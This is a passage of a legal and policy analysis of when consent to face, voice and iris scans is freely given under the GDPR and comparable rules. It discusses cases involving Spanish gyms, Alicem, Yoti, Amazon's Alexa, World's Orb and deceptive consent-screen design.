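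The decision is a weaker precedent on making a scan a condition of use than its facts suggest. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2747*, an entry in a database of fines, dates it to 26 June 2025 and lists three failings: Sidecu had no sufficient legal basis, informed members inadequately and carried out no impact assessment. MLex's *Fitness company Sidecu pays Spanish GDPR fine* (2025) reports that the processing took place without customers' prior consent. The company had wrongly believed that a face pattern was not personal data. It was Facua that argued that members could not have consented freely, because they had no other way in. Because Sidecu paid the fine, no court reviewed the case.

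The AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* describes a harder case, that of Macrofit, a chain in the Canary Islands that required both a card and a fingerprint. The fingerprint template existed only on the member's card, key ring or bracelet, and the turnstile compared the finger with that template. Macrofit had introduced the system in October 2015 after security problems, so that members could not lend their cards. It had more than 20,000 members on average and knew of two complaints. It relied on consent, yet it told the regulator that it had offered no alternative because the system did not allow one.

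Checking one person against one template is about the least intrusive form a compulsory scan can take. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, repeated its July 2025 opinion that such a check can often be more proportionate than searching a database, especially where consent is free and informed. But it did not approve Macrofit's system. It closed the file without a penalty because the gyms had shown diligence by already replacing fingerprints with a QR code that the member's phone generates shortly before entry.

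The gym's switch from fingerprints to QR codes is good evidence that a gym can admit its members without biometrics. A code is probably easier to pass to a friend than a fingerprint, so the gym gives up some control. But stopping members from sharing a subscription protects the gym's income and is not what members pay for, so it is hard to call it the main subject matter of the contract. In another file, the AEPD records that a project testing face recognition for activating charging points dropped the technology after an unfinished impact assessment and also switched to QR codes.

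### Whether the alternative is real

A Spanish gym that offers a card as an alternative to the face scan is in a better legal position than it was a few years ago. The law firm ECIJA (2025) reports that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, previously doubted whether consent could justify biometric access control, and in 2025 clearly accepted for the first time that it might.

The gym itself has to offer an alternative to the scan. The EDPB rejects the argument that people have a choice because they can go to a competitor. Under that argument, the freedom to refuse would depend on what other companies offer, and each company would have to keep checking that its rivals had not changed their terms.

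A company can also be fined when it offers a real alternative to a scan. Aena, which runs Spain's airports, let passengers choose to board using facial recognition. After the AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator, fined it, Aena (2025) stressed that passengers had voluntarily given informed consent. According to TodoAlicante (2025), a regional news site, the regulator found the processing neither necessary nor proportionate, because less intrusive means could achieve the same objectives.

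Companies need to offer a working alternative for consent to be free, but that alternative suggests that they don't need the scan. Article 7(4) concerns whether a person could refuse, while the duty to assess high-risk processing in Article 35 concerns whether the processing is proportionate to its purpose. A company might satisfy both by being honest about the purpose. If an airport offers face boarding as a convenience for people who want a shorter queue, a paper boarding pass does not serve the same purpose. If the airport justifies the system as a security measure, it has to explain why passengers who decline the scan can board safely without it.

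Refusing a scan can also mean having to go to an office in person. FC Barcelona ran a census in which members could update their details online or at the club's offices. One member complained that the online process could not be finished without a face scan. The club also offered a voice profile. PPC Land reports that 72,187 of the 96,343 people who completed the process online (about 75%) agreed to a face or voice profile, compared with 160 of 12,249 in person (about 1%). This gap doesn't measure the effect of the online screen, because members who disliked biometrics may have gone to the office for that reason, and staff may have put the question differently. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the club €500,000 over its impact assessment.

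### Alicem, the French identity app

Alicem was an Android app from the French interior ministry that let people prove their identity to public services online. To open an account, a user held a biometric passport or residence permit against the phone, which read the photograph stored on the chip. The user then filmed their face while making certain movements, and software compared the video with the photograph. There was no other way to open an account.

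Before the French interior ministry launched its Alicem identity app, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, concluded that users' consent to the required face scan would not be free. It proposed alternatives such as an identity check at a government office or a video call with an official. The ministry went ahead, and La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État to annul the decree that created the app.

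The court refused on 4 November 2020. It found no evidence that another fully remote method offered the same level of assurance when the ministry issued the decree. It also held that people who refused face recognition suffered no detriment, because they could use the same public services through FranceConnect, a sign-in system that accepts other official accounts.

The CNIL and the Conseil d'État disagreed about which service the user had asked for. The CNIL took it to be the app, which required a face scan, while the Conseil d'État took it to be access to public services, for which the app was one of several options. The court's reading is reasonable where the state runs all the options and they all give access to the same services. It would be less convincing if some services had accepted only Alicem, which was a real possibility because the app was designed to offer higher assurance than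 the existing accounts.

The finding on necessity was narrow because the court compared only fully remote methods, which excluded a visit to a government office. The judgment also came before the CJEU's 2023 test, which requires the controller to show that there are no workable alternatives. France has since replaced Alicem with France Identité, which relies on the chip in the identity card and a personal code.

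### The Alexa setting that Amazon removed

Companies can also remove an alternative that already exists. Until 28 March 2025, owners of three Echo models in the United States could switch on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". The speaker then turned speech into text itself and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon ended the setting because it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that rely on its cloud servers. It moved those users to a setting that sends recordings to Amazon and deletes them after the request is handled. Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, does not work for people who choose not to let Amazon save recordings.

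The setting never existed in Europe, so the GDPR did not apply to the change, but the four questions are still useful. Owners wanted the speaker to answer requests. The old setting is strong evidence that the three models could do so without sending a recording, at least for the requests they handled at the time. After the change, owners could avoid sending recordings only if they stopped talking to the device, and talking to it is most of what people buy it for.

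Amazon's best argument is that the service had changed. A large language model that holds a conversation may need far more computing power than a kitchen speaker has, and a company does not have to sell an old product forever. This argument justifies the change for the new features. It is weaker for timers and light switches, which the speaker had been handling locally, and weaker still for people who had bought the device partly because of the setting.

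Amazon also said that fewer than 0.03% of its customers used the setting. This figure understates use among customers who had the choice, because most customers had another model, lived elsewhere or used another language. If one customer in ten had an eligible speaker, 0.03% of all customers would be 0.3% of those with a choice. The setting was also off by default, so the figure partly reflects people's tendency to leave defaults unchanged. Article 7(4) protects individual consent, so even an accurate low figure would show only that few people needed the alternative.

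### Yoti and the security of an identity app

The AEPD ordered Yoti to change its app. Yoti concluded that it could comply only by offering a way into the app without a face scan, which it was unwilling to do. On 10 September 2026 it removed the Digital ID app from the Spanish app stores while its appeal continued. Existing users can keep the version on their phones but receive no updates, and Yoti advised them to store a recovery file in case an update causes problems when the app returns.

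Yoti requires a scan when a user adds an identity document, recovers an account after losing a phone, changes the PIN or deletes the account. PPC Land (2026) quotes Yoti's view that there are "no credible, cost-effective alternatives" with equal security and convenience. This argument is stronger than a general preference for biometrics, because a phone thief would want to do any of these four things. The thief often has access to the owner's text messages and email as well, and would receive a one-time code sent to the phone. An identity account is also worth more to a criminal than a gym membership, because it can be used to impersonate its owner elsewhere.

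Yoti's second argument resembles the reasoning in the Alicem case. Yoti requires every organisation that accepts its Digital ID to also offer a non-biometric option, so someone buying an age-restricted product can refuse Yoti and prove their age another way. On this view, the service is proof of age, and the scan is a condition only of using one way of providing it.

The regulator also has a strong case. A person who chose Yoti asked for an identity app and cannot refuse the scan within it. Yoti points to alternatives from other organisations, but the EDPB does not accept that consent is free because a different controller offers an alternative. In Alicem, by contrast, one state offered both routes. The AEPD also held, in a February 2026 warning to the company behind the iris-scanning network World, that a controller must choose the least intrusive of equally effective measures and consider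 whether a non-biometric one would do. Yoti also requires a face scan to delete the account, so a person who wants to withdraw from face matching must go through it once more.

The outcome then depends on what counts as "equally effective", and the public debate has left out some of the options. Yoti compares face scans with PINs, passwords and codes sent by text or email. PPC Land points out that this omits passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a device and now widely used by large consumer platforms. A phone usually lets the user unlock a passkey with a fingerprint, face or screen lock, so the user can avoid biometrics by choosing the screen lock.

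Neither Yoti's list nor the passkey reply includes a check by a person. A trained employee could compare the user with their identity document on a video call, much as the CNIL proposed for Alicem. Because no software would compute a template, the comparison would probably not involve biometric data under Article 4(14). Yoti could fairly reply that these calls would be slow, expensive and vulnerable to synthetic video, and that it has tens of millions of users. But most users would probably choose the scan, so very few would need a call. Courts have not settled whether an expensive alternative counts as "workable" under the CJEU's test, and the appeal in Spain could be one of the first cases to decide it.

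The UK has treated the same app more favourably. In an answer to Parliament on 27 March 2026, the minister Ian Murray described the Digital ID service as certified under the British framework for digital verification services (Parallel Parliament, *Yoti*, 2026).

### The warning about the EU identity wallet

The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the trade body for companies that sell age checks, argues that the problem extends well beyond Yoti. By the end of 2026, every EU country must offer its citizens a digital identity wallet, a phone app for proving who they are and sharing official documents. AVPA's *Biometrics, Digital Identity and GDPR* (2026) interprets the AEPD's decision as barring any app from making a biometric the only way to confirm that stored identity data belong to the user.

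AVPA's main argument is that a teenager can borrow an older sister's PIN but not her face. An app that matches the face at each transaction gives a shop good evidence that the person holding the phone is the person whose age was verified. AVPA adds that passkeys no longer prevent lending, because Apple and Google now let users share them. If the law makes the scan optional, people who intend to lend their PIN will be among the most likely to choose one, which defeats the check's purpose of protecting children rather than the account holder.

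The best argument for a compulsory face or voice scan is that it protects third parties. Article 7(4) of the GDPR does not easily account for this benefit, because it weighs the company's service against the individual's freedom. If a scan protects only the user, the company has less reason to overrule someone who prefers a PIN and accepts a higher risk of losing their own account.

However, the argument fits per-transaction matching better than it fits Yoti's app. Yoti requires a scan at four moments, and showing a proof of age is not one of them, so an adult who hands over the phone and the PIN might avoid the scan entirely. AVPA also exaggerates when it claims that coercion cannot transfer a face. A robber can hold the phone up to its owner, and a willing adult can look into the camera for a child. Face matching makes lending harder, though still possible, and that may be enough to justify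 it.

In its statement, the AVPA says the AEPD found, under Article 7(4), that consent cannot be free when it is a condition of the service. The AEPD's resolution quotes that article but does not base its reasoning on it. The AVPA's reading is a sensible prediction of where the regulator is heading, but the AEPD has not established it as a rule.

The decision's effect on the wallet is less clear than AVPA's warning suggests. AVPA acknowledges that the wallet's technical framework already allows a PIN instead of a biometric for unlocking the wallet and confirming transactions. The decision is therefore consistent with the wallet's design, and AVPA's underlying objection is that the design is too weak, since someone who sees a user enter their PIN could gain access to their payments, property transactions and pension. Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision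 could tank EU Wallet scheme* adds that the European Commission's own age-verification app would appear to be affected too. AVPA has asked the EDPB for guidance so that one national decision doesn't settle the matter for everyone.

The AEPD has responded by arguing for alternatives for people who cannot use a face scan, as well as those who don't want to. Biometric Update's *AEPD makes case for alternatives to EUDI Wallet, biometric authentication* summarises a blog post in which the regulator warns that algorithms may work poorly for women, people with darker skin and people with asymmetrical faces. Older people's faces may have changed since the photograph on file, and some disabled people cannot position themselves for the camera. The regulator also wants rules against treating people worse for not using the wallet. The law firm Bird & Bird's *The European Digital Identity Wallet* reports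 the regulator's underlying view that identity is a fundamental right and not a service.

A person can live without a particular photo app, but if banks and public offices come to expect a digital identity wallet, refusing it could do far more harm. Providers then have to offer some alternative, even a less secure one, because the system cannot exclude everyone whose face the software fails to match. Biometric Update objects that Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) is asking for an equivalent that doesn't exist, since nothing else links a person to a wallet as reliably, and the closest option, an in-person check, is slower. The objection is sound if "alternative" means a remote method that is equally strong and fast. But a provider could offer an in-person check, or a PIN with lower limits on what the wallet can do. Either would give people who refuse the scan a usable, though less convenient,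 option.

### Rules in Colorado and China

Article 7(4) of the GDPR is worded generally, so regulators have to infer when a company may require a scan. Lawmakers in Colorado and China have written specific rules on this.

Colorado amended its privacy act in 2024, and the changes took effect on 1 July 2025. A company may not refuse a good or service to consumers who decline to let it collect or use a biometric identifier, unless the identifier is necessary to provide the good or service. It also may not charge a different price or provide a different quality to people who exercise their rights under the act. The ban on price differences is stricter than the CJEU's position, which allows an appropriate fee. The act does not define "necessary", and individuals cannot sue under it, so the word's meaning will depend largely on the state attorney general and local prosecutors.

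China had a dispute similar to the Spanish gym cases years before its Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology took effect on 1 June 2025. In 2019 a wildlife park in Hangzhou told annual pass holders that they would need to enrol their faces to get in. Guo Bing, a law professor who had bought a pass that worked by fingerprint, sued. The courts ordered the park to pay him 1,038 yuan and delete his data, largely because it had changed the terms of the contract.

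Under the measures, organisations must not make face recognition the only means of verification if another technical method can achieve the same purpose or meet the same business requirement, unless state rules provide otherwise. They must give anyone who refuses face verification another reasonable and convenient way to verify their identity. They also must not mislead or coerce people into accepting face verification on the pretext of handling their business or improving service.

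| Rule | When a company may insist on the scan | What it owes a person who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 7(4), on the CJEU's reading of "necessary" | When the service is impossible without it and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists | An equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee |
| Colorado, 2024 amendment | When the identifier is necessary to provide the good or service | The good or service, without a worse price or quality for exercising privacy rights |
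| China, 2025 measures (faces only) | When no other method achieves the same purpose, or state rules provide otherwise | Another reasonable and convenient way to verify identity |

The three rules could produce different results for an app like Yoti's. In Colorado, the company would argue that the service it provides is secure identity verification, which is the same dispute as in Spain. The Chinese rule seems to make that argument harder, because a person who refuses face verification is entitled to a reasonable and convenient alternative, and the text does not require the alternative to be equally secure. However, the Chinese rule's exception for other state rules could remove the protection where people may need it most. The Chinese measures also don't cover voices, and they exclude the use of face data to research face recognition or train its algorithms.

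### Products made from a face or voice

Unlike a gym, a voice-cloning service cannot provide what the customer asked for, speech in their own voice, without processing that voice. Article 7(4) of the GDPR therefore does not prevent the company from requiring a recording. The same reasoning applies to personal avatars. People who do not want to provide a recording can choose a stock voice, but that is a different product, and the cloning company does not have to supply it.

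Only the steps that produce the output are necessary. A customer who orders one narration needs the company to keep the voice model until the narration is finished, and a subscriber needs it until they cancel. Neither needs the company to add the voice to a public library or train its general model on the recordings. If a text-to-speech app required customers to clone their voices before using its stock voices, the condition would fail the necessity test, since the company can deliver stock voices without a clone.

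Checking that the voice belongs to the customer is a harder case. The check is not technically necessary, because the clone would sound the same without it. But a PIN only proves that someone controls an account, not whose voice is on the recording, so the usual alternatives to a biometric don't work here. The check also protects people whose voices others might steal. This argument resembles AVPA's about lending but is stronger, because the customer has already chosen to submit their voice. If a customer objected to an additional template, a service could still have an employee, rather than software, compare the voices.

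A company that requires face login has to justify the requirement on security grounds. That argument will usually fail for an ordinary photo app, but it is at least seriously arguable for an identity app.

A website may have a legal duty to check ages, but a face scan isn't the only way to do it. PPC Land notes that the EDPB's ten principles for age checks, adopted in February 2025, require the least intrusive method available. That method could still use a face scan, since an estimate from a selfie that the provider deletes at once may reveal less than a passport that it keeps on file. For many people, the best arrangement is a choice between the two, which also helps those whose age the model misjudges.

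Meeting software can also usually label speakers without voice templates. In an online meeting, participants normally join from separate accounts, so the software can label remarks by account. If several people share a microphone, it can separate them as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" and let someone fill in the names afterwards. This still involves comparing voices, so a company would have to check whether it counts as biometric processing, but it doesn't require enrolment or a template that is kept after the meeting. A company that refuses to transcribe a meeting until everyone has enrolled their voice is making a convenience mandatory, and the people affected may include guests who never chose the product.

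## Rewards, employers and other pressure to agree

A gym that lets members enter with either a face scan or a card can still push them towards the scan. It might charge card users more, or pay members who enrol their faces. It may not need to do either with its employees, because a receptionist who worries about her shifts may enrol as soon as her manager asks.

A penalty leaves people worse off for refusing, while a reward leaves them better off for agreeing. In an unequal relationship, refusing can feel risky even when nobody has threatened or promised anything.

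Under Recital 42 of the GDPR, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without "detriment", which includes penalties. Under Recital 43, a controller should not rely on consent where there is a "clear imbalance" between it and the person, as there often is when the controller is a public authority. Neither recital mentions rewards. The EDPB accepts that the GDPR does not rule out all incentives, but it expects the controller to show that consent was still free.

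The board uses two examples to distinguish detriment from the loss of a permissible incentive. In the first, a lifestyle app asks for consent to read the phone's motion sensor, which it does not need, and works only partly once the user withdraws consent. The board counts this as detriment, so the consent was never valid and the company must delete the data. In the second, a fashion retailer offers discounts tailored to a subscriber's shopping history. A subscriber who withdraws consent goes back to the general discounts and loses only a permissible incentive.

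Deciding whether a price difference rewards consent or penalizes refusal requires a baseline. Suppose the gym charges €40 a month. If it cuts the price to €32 for members who enter by face, those who refuse pay what they always paid. If it raises the price to €48 and takes €8 off for face entry, those who refuse pay more than before, although the gap is €8 in both cases. A new gym has no earlier price to compare with. The fairest baseline is probably the price members would pay if the gym had never introduced the scan, though a regulator would have to estimate it.

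### An iris scan for cryptocurrency

The best-known biometric reward came from World, a project of the company Tools for Humanity that was called Worldcoin until 2024. World aims to give each person a World ID, a digital proof that its holder is human and has registered only once. To get one, a user installs an app, accepts a consent form and looks into the Orb, a camera that photographs the eyes and computes a string of ones and zeros called an iris code. The system counts the positions at which this code differs from each code on file. If no stored code is close enough, the system keeps the new one and registers the user, who can then claim a fixed amount of the Worldcoin cryptocurrency and further grants at intervals. The Spanish magazine La Marea reported that about 4 million people had been scanned worldwide as of March 2024, including some 300,000 in Spain by early February.

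The payment that brought people to the Orb also gave World a reason never to delete the data it collected there. A project that pays every new person has to stop people from registering twice, and World did this by keeping everyone's code.

### Spain's suspension in 2024

In March 2024 the AEPD ordered Tools for Humanity to stop scanning people in Spain and to block the data it already held. The AEPD's *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional* describes the company giving people cryptocurrency in return for scans in shopping centres in Madrid and other cities. People had complained that the company scanned minors, explained too little and would not let them withdraw consent. One complainant said that the online deletion form needed a code that always arrived after it had expired.

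The AEPD concluded that the company could not rely on consent, because people were not properly informed and, according to the complaints, had no way to withdraw. It mentioned the payment in its account of the facts but did not include it among these reasons. Bavaria's regulator led the case because the company's European base was in Germany, so the AEPD had to use an urgent power that lasts at most three months.

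Tools for Humanity asked the Audiencia Nacional to lift the order at once, but the court refused on 11 March (Audiencia Nacional press release, 2024). The court put the public interest in data protection above the company's mainly economic interest, and noted that the company could claim compensation if it later won. It ruled only on the urgent request and did not decide whether the consent was valid. When the order expired, the company made a binding promise not to resume operations in Spain until the end of the year or a final Bavarian decision, according to *Worldcoin zobowiązuje się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii* by the Polish regulator UODO (2025).

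### The Bavarian decision

Bavaria's regulator, the BayLDA, issued its decision on World in December 2024. The published text, BayLDA (2025), shows that World relied on two legal bases for using iris codes. It relied on users' consent to compute their code with the Orb and compare it with those on file, and on legitimate interest to store the code and compare later users with it. Users could therefore withdraw consent only between ticking the box and finishing the scan, a period of a few minutes to a few days.

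Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interest, so the BayLDA found the storage unlawful. It ordered World to delete the codes collected since July 2023, to obtain explicit consent for storage and to let people have their codes erased. The company said it would appeal, according to the BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024).

The BayLDA treated the reward as a question of fairness. It wrote that the payment, the permanent storage and the lack of any way out together gave the impression that World "wishes to buy the Iris codes", which it contrasted with the EU principle that personal data are not a commodity. It noted that a separate company paid out the coins and that no company in the project was obliged to pay them, so users gave up a lasting identifier for a reward they had no enforceable right to. The BayLDA did not decide whether the payment meant that consent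 to the scan itself was not freely given, because individual complaints on that point were still pending.

World's main defence was that nobody has to take part. The BayLDA agreed that people visit an Orb voluntarily, but held that participation stops being voluntary once they register, because World then keeps their code whether or not they want it to. It also reasoned that storing the code temporarily would be enough to deter double payments. With the coin worth about $2, few people would treat repeat registration as a source of income if they could not register again straight away.

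### Brazil's ban on payment

In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, barred Tools for Humanity from offering cryptocurrency or any other compensation for iris scans, while leaving the scans themselves legal. In his vote, *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, Sabbat (2025), one of the authority's directors, quotes his colleague Miriam Wimmer's reasoning. She found that money could be a person's main or only reason for agreeing, that people who need it give little thought to the risks, and that the effect grows with economic pressure. Sabbat added that the company had concentrated its scanning sites in outlying areas used by people on low incomes, and that media coverage had advertised the chance to earn money.

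The company then tried to separate the payment from the scan. In March 2025 it proposed that staff at scanning sites stop helping people with the reward. Users would have to install a separate mini-app to claim it and would receive it gradually as they used the service. In *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, the vote that decided the request, Miola (2025) rejected this as a mere "layer of distance" because people would still be paid for their irises. He also refused to let the company switch its legal basis from consent to fraud prevention while that consent was under investigation.

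In May the company offered to pay people nothing for their own scans. Instead, 24 hours after being verified, users could invite friends and earn coins for each friend who was scanned. The authority's technical staff thought this broke the direct link between data and money. Sabbat disagreed, because every payment still depended on someone's biometric data. His view is also persuasive because the friend receives the invitation from someone who will profit if they accept, and can start earning the same way the next day. The board upheld the ban on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2025).

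These decisions are provisional, and the ANPD was still examining whether the consent was valid. The company stopped scanning in Brazil after the ban, although the ban did not require it to. This suggests the reward mattered to the business, but it does not show how many people would have come to be scanned without it.

### Kenya's High Court

Kenya's High Court went further on 5 May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group. People in Kenya had received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly $50). The court held that the company had collected biometric data without an adequate impact assessment and had used cryptocurrency to induce consent. It ordered the company to delete the data within seven days, supervised by Kenya's data commissioner.

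This is the ruling on World that most clearly supports the view that a payment can invalidate consent. But the missing assessment was a separate failing, so the judgment is weaker authority against a company that assesses the risks properly and then pays people.

### Spain's warning in 2026

In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the AEPD that it would reopen in Spain in February, with a site in Barcelona. Users there would receive benefits such as digital subscriptions and local or online services instead of tokens. The company wrote that a new system "enables verification without transferring or storing special categories of personal data". It said that images would stay encrypted on the user's phone and that the system would anonymise the iris data once the data left the Orb.

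The AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) disputes this account. The Orb still appeared to compute a code from a person's iris to check whether that person had already registered, and such a code fits the definition of biometric data. The AEPD also noted that "your device" seemed to mean the company's own app on the phone, so users would not fully control the data it held. Storing data on the phone reduces the harm from a central leak, but it does not change what the Orb computes.

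The AEPD also found that the company's impact assessments had not established whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, which requires considering a non-biometric alternative. The company's privacy documents did not explain its legal basis for processing biometric data or how people could exercise their rights. The published warning does not discuss whether subscriptions would be a more acceptable reward than tokens. Subscriptions probably put less pressure on people to agree, because they can't be used to pay for expenses like rent, but Brazil's ban on compensation in any form would cover them too.

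The warning, dated 13 February, was not a fine or a finding that the company had broken the law, as PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) notes. Three days later, the AEPD announced that the relaunch had been postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

### Is payment a form of coercion?

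Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether paying volunteers undermines their consent. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people, defines coercion as an overt threat of harm to obtain compliance. By that definition World coerced nobody, since people who declined the Orb scan were no worse off than before. The philosophers Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller defended payment to research participants on these grounds in 2008. Most people also take jobs mainly for the money, and few people think this alone makes their employment contracts invalid.

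The Belmont Report has a separate term, undue influence, for an excessive or improper reward. The worry is that a large enough sum leads people to overlook risks that would otherwise make them refuse. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel replied in 2004 that ethics committees already reject studies with unreasonable risks, so payment can only draw people into studies that are reasonable to join. Some experimental evidence supports him. In 2021 Scott Halpern and colleagues reported that they had offered patients different sums to join two real clinical trials and found no evidence that higher payments made patients overlook the risks.

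Emanuel's argument depends on independent review before anyone receives an offer. Under the GDPR, a company assesses the risks itself and does not normally need outside approval. People who join a clinical trial also have a consent discussion with trained staff, unlike visitors to a shopping centre. Wimmer found that many Brazilians seemed unaware that the scan was meant to create a global digital identity.

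That finding could support better explanations instead of a ban on payment. A company could quiz people on what data it will keep and for how long, and pay only those who answer correctly. It could also let them delete the data later without returning the money. World did neither in its early years, so the rulings from that period offer little guidance on a company that does both.

A ban on payment would also let a company collect irises for nothing while denying poorer people money that they might reasonably want. The argument for a ban is that the person gets the money now but bears the risk for life, and people under financial pressure are the least able to refuse. Under the GDPR, consent can be invalid even without coercion, because the EDPB treats any inappropriate pressure or influence that stops people from exercising free will as invalidating it.

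Payment alone is therefore a weak reason to reject consent, but it becomes a strong one when people do not understand what they are giving up or cannot undo the decision. Paying adults to photograph themselves for an age-estimation model, with a right to have the pictures deleted, is much easier to defend than the scans in Madrid.

### Paying to refuse

Some websites let users either accept tracking for advertising or pay for a version without it, a model known as "consent or pay". The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) covers large online platforms that use this model for behavioural advertising, which relies on detailed profiles of what people do online. It concludes that, in most cases, a platform offering only those two options will not obtain valid consent. The EDPB suggests adding a free version with less intrusive advertising, such as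 ads based on topics that users pick from a list.

The board first considers detriment. Someone who neither consents nor pays loses the service, and perhaps also their contacts, professional network or years of stored content. The board is especially wary of services that attract users for free and introduce the choice later, when leaving has become difficult. It also considers whether there is an imbalance of power, which a platform's market position can create even if the platform is not dominant under competition law. It warns against turning data protection into "a premium feature reserved for the wealthy or the well-off".

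Alliance Digitale, a French industry body, objects in its *Position Paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024) that the GDPR has no category of "large online platform" and that the EDPB's opinion departs from the case law. Because the CJEU allows an appropriate fee, the EDPB does not call "consent or pay" unlawful in principle. But it reads the court's words as dealing mainly with conditionality, so a company that charges a fee must still show that refusing consent causes no detriment.

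Meta challenged the opinion, and in April 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the opinion does not bind companies. The same month, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest platforms, for offering only the two options. Meta later agreed to give EU users a choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026. The UK's ICO has been more permissive. Its January 2025 guidance allows consent or pay if the company can show that people choose freely, taking into account the fee, the balance of power and whether the versions are equivalent.

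The opinion does not cover biometrics, but much of its reasoning on detriment applies. If the photo app, after five free years, told users to let it train on their faces or pay €5 a month, those with thousands of pictures in the app would find it hard to leave. A free version with ordinary advertising and no training would give them a real choice. A gym has a weaker case for charging members who refuse a face scan at the door. A website's fee can replace lost advertising income, but a member who uses a card costs the gym little more than the price of the card.

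### Employers

Employers can put pressure on staff without offering or threatening anything. The EDPB considers it unlikely that staff can refuse a request from their employer without fearing the consequences, so consent at work is valid only in exceptional cases. Its example of such a case is a film crew working in part of an office, where employees who do not want to appear are given equivalent desks elsewhere and are not penalised.

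In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure, a British operator of leisure centres, and associated trusts to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record attendance. The system covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. Serco had not relied on consent, arguing instead that it needed the scans to run its contracts with staff and to meet its duties as an employer. The ICO found that cards or fobs would have been enough. It also found that Serco had not proactively offered staff an alternative and had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid. Although consent was not the legal basis, the ICO still took the imbalance of power into account and thought employees were unlikely to feel able to refuse.

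Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had asked staff to record their facial expressions to train its models, and that some had declined. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had told employees to provide their faces and voices to train its AI companions, and had presented this as part of the job. Staff signed releases granting xAI a perpetual licence to use the recordings.

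The reports leave some doubt about how free employees were to refuse. Under the GDPR, a release signed as a job requirement would almost certainly not be valid consent, and paying wages for the recording would not change that if refusing put the job at risk. American law can be more lenient. The Illinois biometric act, for example, expressly allows an employer to require a written release as a condition of employment. Such a requirement is easier to defend for an actor hired to perform on camera than for an employee whose job did not involve being recorded when they accepted it.

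### Children

Small rewards can easily sway children, who may not understand that an iris code lasts a lifetime. World set a minimum age of 18, but at first its app only asked users to confirm that they were old enough. The complaints in Spain alleged that World had scanned minors, and the BayLDA left the protection of minors to separate proceedings. When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent to consent for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. Teenagers past that age still face pressure, as when 14-year-olds were enrolled in Yoti's research by default. The EDPB holds that platforms should not show children behavioural advertising, and so should not ask them to consent to it or pay to avoid it. It also lists a mainly young audience among the signs of a clear imbalance between a company and its users, which would count against any company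 that offers teenagers rewards for face or voice data.

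## Consent screens that steer the answer

A company can influence people's answers through the design of its consent screen, even if it offers no reward and makes no threat. Suppose the photo app asks new users whether it may group their pictures by face. It shows a large coloured button marked "Turn on" and, below it, a small grey link marked "More settings". Users who want to refuse must follow the link and find the right option. The app has preselected nothing, and everyone who presses "Turn on" performs an affirmative act. But some of them would have refused if refusing had been as easy, and the company can't tell which ones.

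Regulators call this kind of steering deceptive design, and many researchers still use the older name "dark patterns". Maloku, Klymenko and colleagues note in *Privacy Starts with UI* (2026) that the field has no agreed definition. Most definitions describe an interface that pushes people towards a choice that benefits the company and that they might not otherwise make.

### Persuasion, poor design and defaults

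Companies may fairly try to persuade users with reasons that users can check, weigh and reject, such as "Face unlock is quicker than typing a PIN." The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Graßl and colleagues cite, objects to manipulation when it serves the manipulator's own interest and bypasses people's ability to deliberate. Nearly every consent screen serves the company's interest, so the useful test is whether the design gives people reasons to consider or makes them less likely to think.

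Poor design can confuse people without steering them. If a bank labels its voice-login switch badly, some customers will turn it on by mistake and others will turn it off by mistake. But if nearly all the mistakes create new voice templates, the design steers customers, even if the designer didn't intend it to. Intent can affect the size of a GDPR fine, but it matters little to whether consent is valid, because a customer who misread the switch has not agreed either way.

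A default determines what happens to people who do nothing, while deceptive design can also influence people who choose an answer. The photo app's screen steers users even though it has no default. A default can also protect people, as when face grouping starts switched off. When a company preselects the answer it wants, the default is itself a deceptive design.

### Six categories

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) is the main European catalogue of these designs, which it sorts into six categories. The board wrote it for social networks, but the GDPR requirements behind it apply to every controller. The examples below are illustrations, some real and some invented, and not findings by the board.

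| Category | What the interface does | Example with a face or voice |
|---|---|---|
| Overloading | Wears people down with requests, options or information | The photo app asks about face grouping again each time a user who refused opens it |
| Skipping | Leads people to overlook the data protection question | Yoti's pre-ticked research box, in a menu that users could finish signing up without visiting |
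| Stirring | Works on people's emotions or uses visual cues to influence them | A voice app puts a crying cartoon beside "No, don't learn my voice" |
| Obstructing | Makes it hard or impossible to get information or control data | World's deletion form, which a Spanish complainant said needed a code that always arrived after it had expired |
| Fickle | Is so inconsistent that people can't find or understand the controls | A meeting app lists its voice-template switch under "Privacy" on the web and "Sound quality" on the phone |
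| Left in the dark | Hides information or leaves people unsure what will happen | World's promise to store images on "your device", which seemed to mean the company's own app |

*What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (Rossi and Parkin, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who work in or alongside EU enforcement bodies. They need solid evidence that an interface breaks a particular legal provision, and a regulator can't fine a company just because its interface fits a category in a researchers' catalogue. The categories do point to the provisions, however. Skipping undermines the requirement that consent be unambiguous, and leaving people in the dark undermines the requirement that it be informed. Repeated prompts can make consent less than free. A deletion form that never works breaks the rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

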